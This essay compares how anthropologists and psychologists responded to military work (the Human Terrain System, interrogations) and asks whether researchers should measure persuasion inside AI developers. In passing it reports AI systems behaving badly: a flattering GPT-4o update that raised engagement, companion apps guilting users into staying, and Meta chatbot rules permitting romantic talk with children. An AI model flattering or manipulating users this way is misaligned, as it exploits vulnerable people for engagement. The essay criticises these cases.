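**Condemnation** is a public statement by a professional body that some conduct or some employer's programme is wrong. Suppose a pharmacy chain pays its pharmacists a bonus for every customer they talk into buying sleeping pills. The pharmacists' association condemns the scheme if it issues a press release calling it a disgrace. The association could also forbid members to take part (a *ban*), punish one person, for example by expelling a pharmacist who took the bonus (a *sanction*), or rewrite the profession's rules to cover similar schemes in future (a *change of code*). A pharmacist who ignores the press release may lose some friends but can keep practising, unlike one who loses a licence.

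The AAA condemned HTS but did not forbid members to join it, and it expelled nobody. It could hardly have punished those who joined, because its 1998 code of ethics stated that it did not judge complaints of unethical behaviour. According to antropologi.info, an audience at the association's annual meeting in late 2007 applauded the suggestion that it expel anthropologists who worked with the military, and a graduate student who defended such work ended up in tears.

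### From Boas to Thailand

The association had once punished a member who complained about colleagues' spying. In December 1919 Franz Boas, the leading American anthropologist of his day, wrote to *The Nation* that unnamed colleagues had "prostituted science by using it as a cover" for espionage. He was objecting to work like that of Sylvanus Morley, an archaeologist who had spied for naval intelligence in Central America. The AAA censured Boas by 20 votes to 10 and withdrew the censure only in 2005.

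During the Second World War, few anthropologists objected to war work. The AAA offered its members' skills to the country in 1941, and in 1943 more than half of American anthropologists were working directly for the war effort, as Sims notes in a history of these disputes.

The consensus broke down in the 1960s. In 1964 the Army began Project Camelot, a study costing up to $6 million and meant to predict and influence social change in developing countries so that governments could head off revolutions. Hugo Nutini, an anthropologist who advised the project, approached scholars in Chile without telling them that the Army was paying. Johan Galtung, a Norwegian sociologist teaching there, had turned down an invitation to join, and his invitation letter proved that the Army was behind the project. Chile's newspapers and senate were outraged, and the Pentagon cancelled Camelot in July 1965. But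 the next day it issued a directive that let the research continue as smaller projects under other names, and within a year Congress had raised the Pentagon's budget for such work from $27.3 million to $34 million.

In 1970 student opponents of the Vietnam War published documents showing that American anthropologists had advised counterinsurgency programmes in Thailand. Eric Wolf and Joseph Jorgensen, who sat on the AAA's ethics committee, denounced those anthropologists. The AAA's board rebuked both men for speaking out, and a committee under Margaret Mead cleared the accused. The members then voted to reject Mead's report. In 1971 the AAA adopted its Principles of Professional Responsibility, which forbade secret research and stated that an anthropologist's first duty is to the people studied. HTS's critics were defending that duty when they objected to scholars working for a brigade.

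### The board's five objections

In its 2007 statement, the board of the American Anthropological Association (2007) made five objections to the use of anthropologists in HTS:

1. They could not always show that they were anthropologists and not soldiers, so they could not properly tell people who they were and what they were doing.
2. Their duties to a military unit might conflict with their duty not to harm the people they studied.
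3. People in a war zone could not freely agree to an interview or freely refuse one.
4. Commanders could use their information to select targets, either soon or much later.
5. By linking anthropology with the US military, they could endanger other anthropologists and the people those anthropologists studied.

The board concluded that HTS was likely to put anthropologists in positions where they would break the code of ethics, but it did not accuse any particular person of doing so. It expressed its "disapproval" of the programme and called it an unacceptable use of anthropological expertise.

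The board admitted that nobody had studied HTS systematically on its behalf. It relied on public information and on advice from CEAUSSIC, a commission the AAA had created in 2005 after members argued over whether to print job advertisements from intelligence agencies. Sims criticises the board for writing some 800 words from press reports without contacting the programme. The complaint is fair, because HTS's managers later answered written questions from CEAUSSIC and might have answered the board's. But most of the five objections rest on undisputed facts, such as that the researchers worked for a brigade, travelled with soldiers and briefed the commander.

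The board lacked enough evidence for its fourth objection. Steve Fondacaro, HTS's first manager, protested that critics wanted proof that nobody could ever use an HTS product to target a person, and that most major works of anthropology would fail this test. He was right that no scholar could meet that standard, but a brigade could act on a team's report far more directly than on a book.

The board also condemned the war itself as one "widely recognized as a denial of human rights" and based on faulty intelligence. This weakened the statement, because it let HTS's defenders dismiss all five points as opposition to the war. The first three objections would apply in any war. The third does, for example, because a farmer questioned beside armed soldiers is no freer to refuse if their cause is just.

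Four days later, the American Anthropological Association's own commission, CEAUSSIC, warned against this in its *Final Report* (2007). It recalled that anthropologists had served gladly in the "good" war of the 1940s and condemned such service in the "bad" war in Vietnam, and argued that their judgement of what was ethical should not depend on whether they approved of the government's policies at the time. The commission had members on both sides of the argument, including a researcher from the Marine Corps' intelligence arm and David Price, a leading critic of HTS. It did not oppose work for the military in general, and it recommended that the association sharpen its code and offer counselling to members considering such jobs.

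### A pledge not to take part

By early October 2007, before the board acted, eleven anthropologists, including Price, Roberto González and Hugh Gusterson, had founded the Network of Concerned Anthropologists. They asked colleagues to pledge not to do research or other work that supported counterinsurgency in Iraq or in related theatres of the "war on terror". The full text of the pledge appears in Small Wars Journal's *Concerned Anthropologists or Scared Anthropologists?* (2007).

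The pledge was narrower than people often assume. Its founders wrote that some of them saw nothing wrong with briefing diplomats or working with peacekeepers. They objected to work that was covert, betrayed the trust of the people studied, or helped one country occupy another. According to González in CounterPunch, more than 1,000 anthropologists signed. That is a large number for a discipline whose main association had about 11,000 members, but anyone who had never thought of joining HTS gave up little by signing.

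Small Wars Journal, a website about military affairs, printed a parody beside the pledge. Its imaginary signatories would rather keep soldiers ignorant, and so prolong the war, than get their hands dirty by saving lives. The joke contains a serious objection. If cultural knowledge lets an army use less force, a scholar who withholds it may share some responsibility for the deaths that follow. The Network answered that the occupation itself was the harm, so anthropologists should not help it run more smoothly. Unlike most of the board's objections, that answer depends on what one thinks of the war.

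In 2010 the Network petitioned Congress to stop funding HTS, and six of the AAA's nine living former presidents signed. Sims emphasises that the other three did not, although they may simply dislike petitions.

### CEAUSSIC's findings in 2009

At the end of 2008 the AAA asked CEAUSSIC to examine HTS itself. The commission, now chaired by Robert Albro, interviewed the programme's managers and some of its social scientists. In October 2009 it reported on HTS as research, as intelligence and as part of counterinsurgency.

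HTS presented its work as research, but as far as the commission could tell, no outside ethics board reviewed it. The commission also saw a "significant likelihood" that military intelligence would use the teams' data, whether or not anyone intended it. How closely a team worked with intelligence staff seemed to depend partly on the social scientist's inclination. The teams studied what a military campaign required, in places where people might feel forced to answer. The commission concluded that work done under these conditions was no longer a "legitimate professional exercise of anthropology".

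Some HTS staff would have agreed. One HTS social scientist told the commission, "This is not ethnography." Sims accepts that the teams' work differed from what anthropologists normally do, but he thinks the commission exaggerated the danger that HTS would come to define anthropology for the Pentagon, since it was one small programme among many. Albro himself later worried that anthropologists rely too heavily on ethics to decide where their colleagues may work. Commanders cared more about whether the teams were useful, which the commission discussed much less.

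The report also contained staffing figures that explain why anthropologists had so little influence over HTS. Circling the Lion's Den (2009), a blog on Afghanistan, gave the figures as 417 employees, of whom 49 had doctorates and 135 had master's degrees. Even if all 49 doctorates had been in anthropology, anthropologists with doctorates would have made up less than an eighth of the staff.

The longest-lasting result of the dispute was probably the change to the AAA's code. The association had relaxed its rule against secrecy in the 1990s, partly because more anthropologists were working for companies. In February 2009 it adopted new language against secret research. It told members not to share results with others while withholding them from the people studied, with a few exceptions to protect the people studied. In 2012 it replaced the whole code with a shorter set of principles that begins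 with "Do No Harm". They also cover *compartmented research*, in which the employer divides up a project so that no researcher knows its full purpose. The AAA calls this ethically problematic because researchers who don't know what a study is for cannot explain it to the people taking part. But the AAA still does not punish members who ignore the principles.

### Effects on HTS

The condemnation did influence anthropologists. Ed Liebow, the AAA's executive director, told Inside Higher Ed in 2015 that the debate had persuaded a very large majority of members that HTS was not a responsible way to work. Few senior anthropologists joined, and those who stayed away were probably the most likely to have objected from inside the program.

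The programme grew despite the condemnation, from about six teams in the field when the board issued its statement to 27 two years later. Montgomery McFate said that applications had gone up after the controversy. This is believable, since the dispute gave HTS free publicity and a recession soon made its salaries more attractive. Applications from anthropologists could still have fallen if more people applied from other disciplines, whose associations had not condemned HTS.

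The dispute may also have made HTS harder to reform. Sims thinks its managers became defensive, and that academics who could have helped correct its faults either stayed away or were unwelcome. But the managers had caused some of the programme's problems themselves by hiring almost anyone who applied.

HTS closed because of the troop withdrawals, not the condemnation. The Army told *USA Today* that "there was no longer a requirement for HTS teams in theater". Vanden Brook (2015), in *Army Kills Controversial Social Science Program*, added that fraud and racial and sexual harassment had plagued the programme. Since at least 2012, its managers had been trying to find it work elsewhere by offering small teams to study places where war had not yet broken out. Congress authorised a trial of this idea in the Pacific, but nobody had advertised any jobs when González wrote in 2015. He suspected that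 the programme's reputation had put off other commands. If so, the anthropologists deserve part of the credit, along with the newspapers that exposed the false timesheets.

Whether HTS closed is disputed. Vanden Brook, in *Army Set to Expand Program (HTS) it Claims it Killed*, later reported that the Army had misled Congress and that the work continued. Davies called this sensationalism and maintained that HTS had ended in 2014. What happened after Project Camelot was cancelled gives some reason to take the suspicion seriously, because condemning a programme by name leaves its sponsor free to do the same work under another name.

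### Psychologists and interrogation

The American Psychological Association (APA) had about 137,000 members, twelve times as many as the AAA, and the Pentagon employed many psychologists. Sims writes that psychologists' alarm over the abuse of prisoners at Abu Ghraib in Iraq broadly paralleled anthropologists' alarm over HTS. Many ordinary APA members were alarmed, but the association's leaders were helping the Pentagon.

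In June 2005 the APA convened a task force on whether psychologists could ethically help interrogate prisoners. Six of its nine voting members had ties to the military or intelligence agencies. After one weekend the task force concluded that psychologists could take part and had a role in keeping interrogations "safe, legal, ethical, and effective". The board approved these conclusions within days, without waiting for the association's elected council.

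Other professions took a stricter view. In 2006 the American Psychiatric Association and the American Medical Association told their members not to take a direct part in interrogations. The Pentagon responded that it would try to use only psychologists, whose profession was willing to take the doctors' place.

In 2008 the APA's members forced a referendum, and 59 per cent voted to keep psychologists out of sites that violated international law or the US Constitution, unless they worked for the prisoners or for an independent human rights group. The association accepted the result as policy but did not make it enforceable under its ethics code. At the end of 2013, after nearly seven years, it closed a complaint against John Leso, an Army psychologist involved in a notoriously harsh interrogation at Guantánamo Bay, without taking action against him.

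After the journalist James Risen accused the APA of complicity in torture, its board hired David Hoffman, a former federal prosecutor, to investigate. His report, published in July 2015, found that APA officials, above all the director of ethics, had colluded with Defense Department officials to keep the association's guidelines loose enough that they constrained the military no more than its own rules did. Their main motive, he found, was to please an important employer of psychologists. He concluded that APA officials had deliberately avoided finding out about abuse, though he did not find that they knew of an existing programme. The ethics director and four others whom Hoffman criticised sued for defamation, arguing that he had ignored military rules that already prohibited abuse.

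That August the APA's council voted 157 to 1 to ban psychologists from national security interrogations. By the end of the year the military had withdrawn psychologists from most work with prisoners at Guantánamo, citing the association's new rules. The ban changed what the Pentagon did within months, which the AAA's condemnation of HTS never did. But the ban came ten years after the task force and more than six years after President Obama had ended the CIA's interrogation programme. It also did not apply to James Mitchell, one of the two psychologists who had built that programme on the idea of learned helplessness, because he had left the APA in 2006. When the association later supported a complaint against him to the Texas licensing board, the board dismissed it.

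### When a profession has leverage

A professional body can change an employer's behaviour if the employer needs people with a particular credential, the profession can take that credential away, and outsiders can see whether someone has broken the rule. The Pentagon wanted qualified psychologists at Guantánamo, and doctors had already refused to take their place. The APA does not issue licences, but many states write its ethics code into their licensing rules, so a psychologist who defied the ban risked losing their licence as well as their membership. The military could keep each interrogation secret, but it could hardly hide that it posted psychologists to the prison.

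Executions in the United States show how much each condition matters. In February 2006 a federal judge required California to have an anaesthetist present when it executed Michael Morales. The two anaesthetists who had agreed to attend withdrew on ethical grounds just before the execution was due to start, and the state called it off. Four years later the body that certifies American anaesthetists announced that it would revoke the certificate of anyone who took part in a lethal injection. Yet other states have continued to execute people, partly by using staff who are not doctors and keeping the execution team's names secret.

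| Case | Does the employer need the credential? | Can the profession take it away? | Can outsiders see a breach? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropologists in HTS | No, it hired other graduates | No | Partly, since most reports were restricted |
| Psychologists at Guantánamo | Yes, after doctors refused | Indirectly, through state licensing boards | Partly |
| Doctors at executions | In some states | Yes | Not where the law hides their names |
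| Social scientists at AI developers | Rarely | Rarely | Seldom inside the company, sometimes in the product |

According to Hoffman's findings, the Pentagon mattered so much to psychologists that the APA had influence over it, but the APA's leaders were reluctant to use that influence for the same reason. Anthropologists, by contrast, could easily condemn HTS because few of them wanted its jobs.

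### Associations and AI developers

Most social scientists at AI developers have no licence to lose, and no association can take away the degrees and experience that got them hired. If every psychologist refused to measure persuasion, a developer could give the work to economists, political scientists or engineers, much as HTS managed without most anthropologists. Developers struggle to replace machine learning researchers, but those researchers do not need a licence or membership of a professional body either.

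Clinicians are the main exception. In October 2025 OpenAI announced that more than 170 mental health experts had helped it improve ChatGPT's answers to people in distress. Psychiatrists and clinical psychologists need a licence to practise, and companies publicise their help because the public trusts their qualifications. If a company used what these advisers had taught it about lonely people to keep them talking for longer, an association could tell clinicians to stop advising the company, and the company would lose something it values.

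Such a rule would be hard to enforce because companies run experiments on users internally. Outsiders can see some of the results in the product. Harvard researchers recorded companion apps making users feel guilty for saying goodbye, and they didn't need anyone's permission to do it. But they could not have told an ethics committee which employee had designed those replies, or whether that person was a psychologist.

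Several associations have published guidance on AI, but most of it concerns products and the people who use them:

- **Psychology.** In early 2025 the APA urged the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection regulator, to act against chatbots that pose as therapists. That June it called for safeguards on teenagers' relationships with chatbots, and in November it warned the public not to rely on chatbots for mental health care. It has also advised psychologists on using AI in their own practice.
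- **Computing.** The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the largest society of computer scientists, tells members in its 2018 code to avoid harm and to put the public good first. It can expel those who break the code. In 2023 it published principles for generative AI that deal with matters such as transparency and personal data. The engineers' association IEEE issued a standard in 2024 on the ethics of machines that imitate empathy, which is close to the subject of persuasion.
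- **Anthropology.** The AAA appears to have issued no statement on AI persuasion. Its 2012 principles apply to anthropologists at AI developers as they do to any others.

The American Political Science Association comes closest to regulating the research itself. Its guidance, adopted in 2020, tells members to consider how their studies affect political processes as well as participants, and not to compromise the integrity of those processes. A political scientist who tested a persuasive chatbot on thousands of voters just before an election would have to consider whether the study could change the result, as well as whether participants had consented.

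As of December 2026, none of these associations appears to have told its members whether they may take a job measuring persuasion or vulnerability for an AI developer, or on what conditions. None seems to have condemned a developer for employing people to do that work, either.

There are understandable reasons for this. HTS was a single named programme with its own budget, and it was part of a war effort. Research on AI persuasion consists of many studies, and most of those in the public record were meant to make products safer. Associations may also be reluctant to offend companies that employ their members and support their work. Google pays the $1 million that accompanies ACM's Turing Award, the most prestigious prize in computing. Nobody has shown that this money affects ACM's ethics policy, but after Hoffman's report, an association drafting rules for AI researchers would be wise to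 disclose which committee members work for developers.

A condemnation like the AAA's would fit AI developers badly. Paid volunteers can refuse to join a persuasion experiment, so the objection about consent mostly fails, and AI companies do not select people to kill. The objections about divided loyalty and later use of the findings are stronger, but they apply to some projects much more than others. A general condemnation would also discourage psychologists from testing whether a chatbot manipulates teenagers, work that most of their colleagues would want done.

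A change to an association's ethics code could be more precise. Before members study who is easiest to influence, the code could require them to get a written answer about which teams will receive the findings and what those teams may do with them. A developer could still hire someone who belonged to no association. But a member who wanted to ask these questions could cite a rule instead of a personal objection, as anthropologists can already do with the AAA's passage on compartmented research.

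## The case for working from the inside

Without a professional rule to follow, a psychologist offered a job measuring persuasion has to decide alone whether to take it. A common reason for accepting is that the company will do the work anyway, so someone careful should be on the staff. HTS's defenders made much the same argument about the Army.

### The argument

The argument has four premises and a conclusion:

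1. The organisation will act whether or not this person joins it.
2. If it understands the people it affects, it will do them less harm.
3. Someone inside can influence how it uses that understanding.
4. If this person refuses, someone less careful will take the job.
5. A careful person therefore may take the job, and perhaps should.

Showing that someone should take a job requires a much stronger argument than showing that taking it is acceptable. A kind nurse can be right to work in a badly run prison, because the prisoners will be better off than with a harsher nurse. But few people would say that every kind nurse has a duty to apply, since patients elsewhere need kind nurses too.

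### Montgomery McFate, George Lucas and their critics

McFate made much of this case in 2005, before HTS existed. She wrote in *Military Review* that the armed forces would use cultural information whether or not anthropologists helped, and asked how reliable it would be if anthropologists refused. In another article that year, she wrote that American soldiers signalled "stop" with a straight arm and a flat palm, which to Iraqis meant "welcome", and that such misunderstandings had been deadly. When critics later accused her of militarising anthropology, she replied that HTS was "anthropologizing the military".

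The philosopher George Lucas, who taught ethics at the US Naval Academy, defended military anthropology in *Anthropologists in Arms* (2009). He thought critics confused three activities: studying soldiers as a culture, teaching at military academies, and working for troops in the field. In his view, only the last raised hard questions about consent and harm. He also thought critics relied too much on a "litany of shame", a list of old scandals such as Project Camelot that proved little about HTS. He argued that they had not shown that helping soldiers understand civilians was wrong in principle.

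Lucas was right about the principle, since hardly anyone would object to teaching a soldier the Iraqi gesture for "stop". But a soldier can learn a gesture in an afternoon without a scholar in the brigade, so McFate's example supports better training more clearly than it supports embedding. Ben Connable, a Marine Corps officer, argued in *All our eggs in a broken basket*, published by the U.S. Army, that spending on HTS came at the expense of long-term programmes to build cultural knowledge within the forces. Fawcett (2009), an Army major, found in *Cultural Understanding in Counterinsurgency* that HTS met the need for social scientists, but he too wanted the whole force to become more culturally competent.

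Roberto González questioned whether the Army would have acted in the same way without the scholars. In CounterPunch he called HTS a propaganda tool that persuaded Americans, especially liberals, that the occupations were benevolent. Official photographs showed its staff drinking tea with Afghan elders and giving sweets to Iraqi children. If he is right, scholars who joined to make the war less harmful also made it easier to continue. Nobody has measured this effect, and it seems unlikely that such a small programme changed public opinion much. González also calls HTS "a bad idea that was badly mismanaged", whereas the common view faults only the management. He argues that contractors cannot easily supply cultural knowledge as a service.

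David Price doubted that insiders have much influence. He had studied the anthropologists who worked for the US government during the Second World War, and found that officials tended to ignore advice that went against existing policy. Alexander Leighton, who led a group of social scientists in the Office of War Information, repeated a saying that administrators use social science as a drunk uses a lamppost, for support rather than light. In 1945 his group had reported that Japanese morale was failing, but the report had little effect on decisions about how to end the war.

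Hugh Gusterson's research suggests that an organisation may change the insider instead. Some of the nuclear weapons designers he studied in California in the 1980s were liberals or churchgoers who had doubted the work, but as they settled in, they came to see it as a way to prevent nuclear war. They may have been right, but colleagues who shared that belief were unlikely to test it. Sims, who is sympathetic to HTS, found that success in the field was "defined by the militarization of the civilian". The social scientists who fitted in best had the most influence, but fitting in may also make it harder to object.

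### George and the weapons laboratory

The philosopher Bernard Williams described a hard case in *A Critique of Utilitarianism* (1973). George has just finished a doctorate in chemistry, has poor health and small children, and cannot find work. An older chemist offers to get him a job in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological weapons. George opposes such weapons. The older chemist says that the laboratory will carry on without him, and that if he refuses, the job will go to a rival who has no such scruples and will pursue the research with more zeal.

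If only results matter, George should take the job. His family would have an income, and the weapons would arrive more slowly. Williams thought this was wrong. He believed that each of us is specially responsible for our own actions, as distinct from what others do after we refuse. George's opposition to these weapons is also one of the commitments that make him who he is. Under a theory that requires him to set it aside whenever that would produce better results, he could not live by his own commitments.

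An obvious objection is that people may die so that George can keep his integrity, and Williams did not think integrity should always win. In a companion case, a captain is about to shoot twenty prisoners but offers to free nineteen if Jim, a visitor, shoots one. Williams thought Jim should probably do it. Jim knows whom he would save, but George has only an older man's guess about how hard a rival would work. The case for joining is therefore stronger when the benefit is large and nearly certain. That was seldom true for HTS recruits and is seldom true for researchers at AI developers.

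George also differs from them in that he would do good only by working slowly and hiding this from his employer. A social scientist who joined HTS to protect villagers had to do the job well, and so does a psychologist who tests whether a chatbot manipulates teenagers. Neither needs to oppose the employer's purpose. Williams's case applies best to a researcher who believes that nobody should do the work at all.

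The case also shows that the risk of a worse person taking a job doesn't always justify taking it yourself. Few people would accept that someone should become a torturer because the government could otherwise hire a crueller one.

### Complicity

**Complicity** means knowingly contributing to a wrong that someone else commits. Suppose a taxi driver takes a man to a house, knowing that he plans to beat up the person who lives there. A driver who also wants the victim hurt is more to blame than one who only wants the fare, but both are complicit. A driver who had no reason to suspect the plan would not be complicit.

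In *On Complicity and Compromise* (2013), Chiara Lepora and Robert Goodin treat complicity as a matter of degree that depends on how serious the wrong is, how much the contribution matters to it, and what the contributor knew or should have known. They also argue that contributing to a wrong can be the best choice available. One of their examples is the refugee camps in Zaire in 1994, where leaders of the Rwandan genocide controlled the refugees and took some of the aid. The French section of Médecins Sans Frontières left in protest, while other agencies stayed because people in the camps needed food and medicine. On this view, the agencies that stayed were complicit to some degree even if they were right to stay.

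Being replaceable does not remove complicity either. In *Complicity* (2000), Christopher Kutz discusses the 1945 bombing of Dresden, which involved so many aircraft that no single crew made a noticeable difference. He argues that each airman was still accountable for what they all did together, because he chose to take part. George could not excuse himself by saying that his rival would have made the same weapon, although he could still say that fewer people would die if he took the job.

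An HTS researcher who described a family's connections in the hope of ending a feud did not share the purpose of an officer who wanted to raid the house. But if the researcher knew that the brigade used such reports to plan raids, and a raid followed, the researcher contributed to it. The dispute over targeting is about whether this ever happened, and it remains unresolved. Similarly, a psychologist at an AI developer who finds out what keeps lonely users talking becomes complicit if the company uses the finding to exploit them and the psychologist could have foreseen this. Asking beforehand who will receive the findings makes complicity less likely and makes it harder to plead ignorance afterwards.

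### Did HTS reduce harm?

The best-known evidence that HTS reduced harm is still the 60 per cent fall in combat operations that Colonel Martin Schweitzer claimed in The New York Times (2007). The newspaper also reported that the first team had noticed a land dispute that let the Taliban bully parts of a major tribe. Schweitzer (2008) later testified before two congressional subcommittees. A blog post about that testimony, *Message to HTS Anthropologists You Need an Experimental Control* (2008), states the main objection in its title.

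Nobody can tell how many operations Schweitzer's brigade would have carried out without the team, because there is no similar brigade without one to compare it with. The United States had just increased its force in eastern Afghanistan from one brigade to two, so each had less ground to cover. Schweitzer also favoured non-lethal methods, and a commander decides how many operations to launch. The figure therefore measures what the brigade chose to do and doesn't show that the area became safer for Afghans.

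HTS had an unusually good opportunity to test its teams' effects properly. In 2007 commanders wanted 26 teams, far more than HTS could supply at once. It could have drawn lots to decide which brigades got a team first, then compared civilian deaths, attacks and raids in brigades with and without one. Some brigades would have had to wait anyway, so the lottery would have had little downside.

Researchers asked commanders for their opinions instead. Davies cites four studies, by West Point, the Center for Naval Analyses, the Institute for Defense Analyses and the National Defense University, and says that most commanders in each valued their teams. The last, which he co-wrote with Christopher Lamb and others, is the most detailed account of how the teams performed. Four separate studies that agree are better evidence than one colonel's estimate, and they make it hard to believe the teams were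 generally useless.

The studies share the weakness of relying mostly on the people the teams were trying to please. González points out that once the Army had adopted counterinsurgency, criticising HTS was a bad career move. Davies, in his reply to *USA Today*, accepts that commanders' views alone are a limited measure. He also says the Center for Naval Analyses had little time with the programme and that HTS refused his own group direct access. Team members judged their teams much more harshly than commanders did.

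Lamb and colleagues also wrote that the teams "collectively were unable to make a major contribution to the counterinsurgency effort". Davies complains that a journalist quoted this out of context, because the passage mainly criticized the Army and the Pentagon. The finding is compatible with commanders' praise, since a team can help one brigade without changing the course of a war. The historian Brian Price says the sociologist Paul Joseph concluded that HTS failed because it did not alter the war's strategy. That is a demanding test for teams of five to nine people. The case for working from the inside requires only that fewer people came to harm, which none of these studies measured.

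Specific cases are better examples of the teams' influence. One team member traced a network of irrigation workers on whom a district's economy depended, and persuaded the unit to stop interfering with the irrigation. Another found that the Army's purchases for a base had raised local prices so much that people thought the soldiers were trying to starve them. Soldiers might do these kinds of harm without noticing. Davies reports that both findings changed procedures across the command, and that neither researcher was an expert on Afghanistan.

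Pierce and Kerr (2012), in *The Human Terrain System in Northeast Baghdad*, describe a similar success. Their team noticed that elected local councils had no real control over the officials who ran public services. On its advice, the brigade took a less active role in the councils so that they would deal directly with the Iraqi government. The team also arranged six Ramadan dinners for officers and local leaders. Pierce and Kerr believe that this built trust, but they call the question of whether the team improved local government "complex and elusive".

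At other times officers ignored what they heard. One brigade commander in Iraq told an Army investigator that he never looked at his team's reports and thought its surveys made local people anxious. In Afghanistan, a team asked 20 to 30 Afghans who worked on a base how the soldiers treated them, and much of what they said was critical. Sims writes that the battalion commander saw the value of the survey, but the second-in-command argued that the Afghans were wrong.

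Some findings reached people who could not act on them. In the autumn of 2008 a team in Iraq interviewed 503 people for a survey of the Sons of Iraq, the militia that the Americans were paying to keep order. The team warned that a minority might return to crime or insurgency if the programme simply ended, but the Iraqi government was already taking over responsibility for the militia. Useful research was easily lost even within the American forces. Howard Clark, who worked in Afghanistan, said that getting HTS reports was "like pulling teeth", and those more than a year or two old were often no longer on the military's network.

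The reforms after 2010 do not settle the matter. Green gives figures on hiring, pay and audits, but his claim that earlier reform might have saved lives depends on "assuming HTS provided value to battlefield commanders". Sims found no evidence that teams in 2012 were more valuable than those in 2008. A better-run programme probably wasted less money, but it may not have protected any more Afghans.

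### When AI developers acted on their research

Research inside AI developers has changed some products and rules in ways that an outsider could recommend but not make. After studying emotional dependence on ChatGPT and working with clinicians, OpenAI announced in October 2025 that its standard safety tests for new models, which already covered suicide and self-harm, would also cover emotional reliance. Google DeepMind said its new threshold for harmful manipulation built on its research into how AI systems manipulate people.

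OpenAI released a flattering update to GPT-4o despite doubts among its own staff, which shows that insiders can be right and still lose the argument. Kashmir Hill and Jennifer Valentino-DeVries reported in *The New York Times* in November 2025 that people who tried the new version were more likely to come back each day. OpenAI gave its staff's judgement more weight only after the public had seen the consequences. After withdrawing the update, the company said that concerns about a model's behaviour could block future releases even when the measurements looked good.

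Commercial pressure continued. In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with the less flattering GPT-5, then brought the old model back for paying customers within days because so many people complained. In October, according to the same *New York Times* report, the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer chatbot was not connecting with users and set a goal of raising daily use by 5 per cent by the end of the year.

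Companies have also set research aside. OpenAI removed persuasion from its framework for catastrophic risks, and reportedly sidelined a study of how ChatGPT steers people's career decisions. In a lawsuit against Meta, American school districts cited an internal project from 2020 in which people who stopped using Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety and loneliness. The districts alleged that Meta ended the research and hid the result. Meta says it stopped because the method was flawed. Even if it was, Meta could have run a better study.

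Employing an ethicist doesn't guarantee that a company will reject harmful rules either. In August 2025 Jeff Horwitz of Reuters reported on a leaked document containing Meta's internal rules for its chatbots, which allowed them to have "romantic or sensual" conversations with children. According to the document, Meta's legal, policy and engineering staff had approved the rules, and so had its chief ethicist. Meta removed the passages allowing these conversations only after Reuters asked about them.

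These cases do not show how often insiders succeed. Companies announce the changes they are proud of, and employees leak the warnings that managers ignored, so the public seldom hears about ordinary decisions. But outside pressure often seems to have helped. OpenAI's new tests for emotional reliance came two months after the parents of Adam Raine sued the company. Its staff knew how to measure the problem, and the lawsuit gave managers another reason to act.

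### Who would take the job instead?

When a scholar refused to join, HTS could nearly always fill the post, but often with someone who lacked the right training. That person might carelessly endanger the people interviewed, or might write incompetent reports that nobody used, which would neither protect villagers nor help anyone to find them. The scholar could not have known which was more likely.

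AI developers can be much choosier, and their salaries attract applicants from many fields. In the earlier invented example, 20 of 80 applicants had strong scruples about harmful uses of their work. If one of those 20 withdraws, a randomly chosen replacement has about a three in four chance of lacking such scruples. The replacement may design studies just as carefully, but is less likely to object when a manager wants to use the results to sell something.

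In a small field, some people are much harder to replace than others. Few researchers can both run experiments on thousands of people and train a large model, so a refusal from one of them might delay a project by months. A refusal from a psychologist who only designs questionnaires would delay it less, and software can already do part of the work, such as counting manipulative techniques in transcripts.

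The case for working from the inside is complicated by how easily a researcher can be replaced. An employer that can easily replace a researcher has little reason to give in to their objections. An employer that can't has to listen, but then refusing to join might also slow the harmful work. A replaceable researcher can still do some good through the many small choices managers never check, such as which risks to test for or which users to include in a study.

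The argument also holds only when psychologists refuse one at a time, since another will then take the job. If nearly all refuse, as doctors did when the Pentagon wanted help with interrogations, the employer has to change its plans or recruit from another profession. But too few may refuse to have this effect if each assumes that refusing is pointless.

### What outsiders can do without access

Outsiders in Afghanistan had one advantage over HTS, which was that the United Nations mission counted civilian deaths and published the figures. President Hamid Karzai also protested repeatedly about air strikes. The outsiders still needed a general to give the order, which came in July 2009 when General Stanley McChrystal, the new American commander, restricted strikes on houses. The United Nations attributed 596 civilian deaths to Afghan government and foreign forces in 2009, 28 per cent fewer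 than the year before, even though many more foreign troops had arrived. This comparison lacks a control too, but it at least measures harm to Afghans.

Much protective research on AI requires no special access, including the studies of companion apps and customer service models and most of AISI's persuasion experiments. Researchers who work outside AI companies can usually publish what they find, and no product team can quietly use it first.

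Outsiders cannot do all of this work. Anthropic measured how often Claude's users show signs of severe vulnerability, which outsiders could not have done because they do not have the conversations. They also seldom see a model early enough to stop its release, and they cannot retrain one that behaves badly. A careful person therefore contributes most inside a developer when the job gives them access to users' conversations or a say in what the company releases. A psychologist hired only to test a finished model on paid volunteers could do nearly the same work at a university, for less pay but with the right to publish the results.
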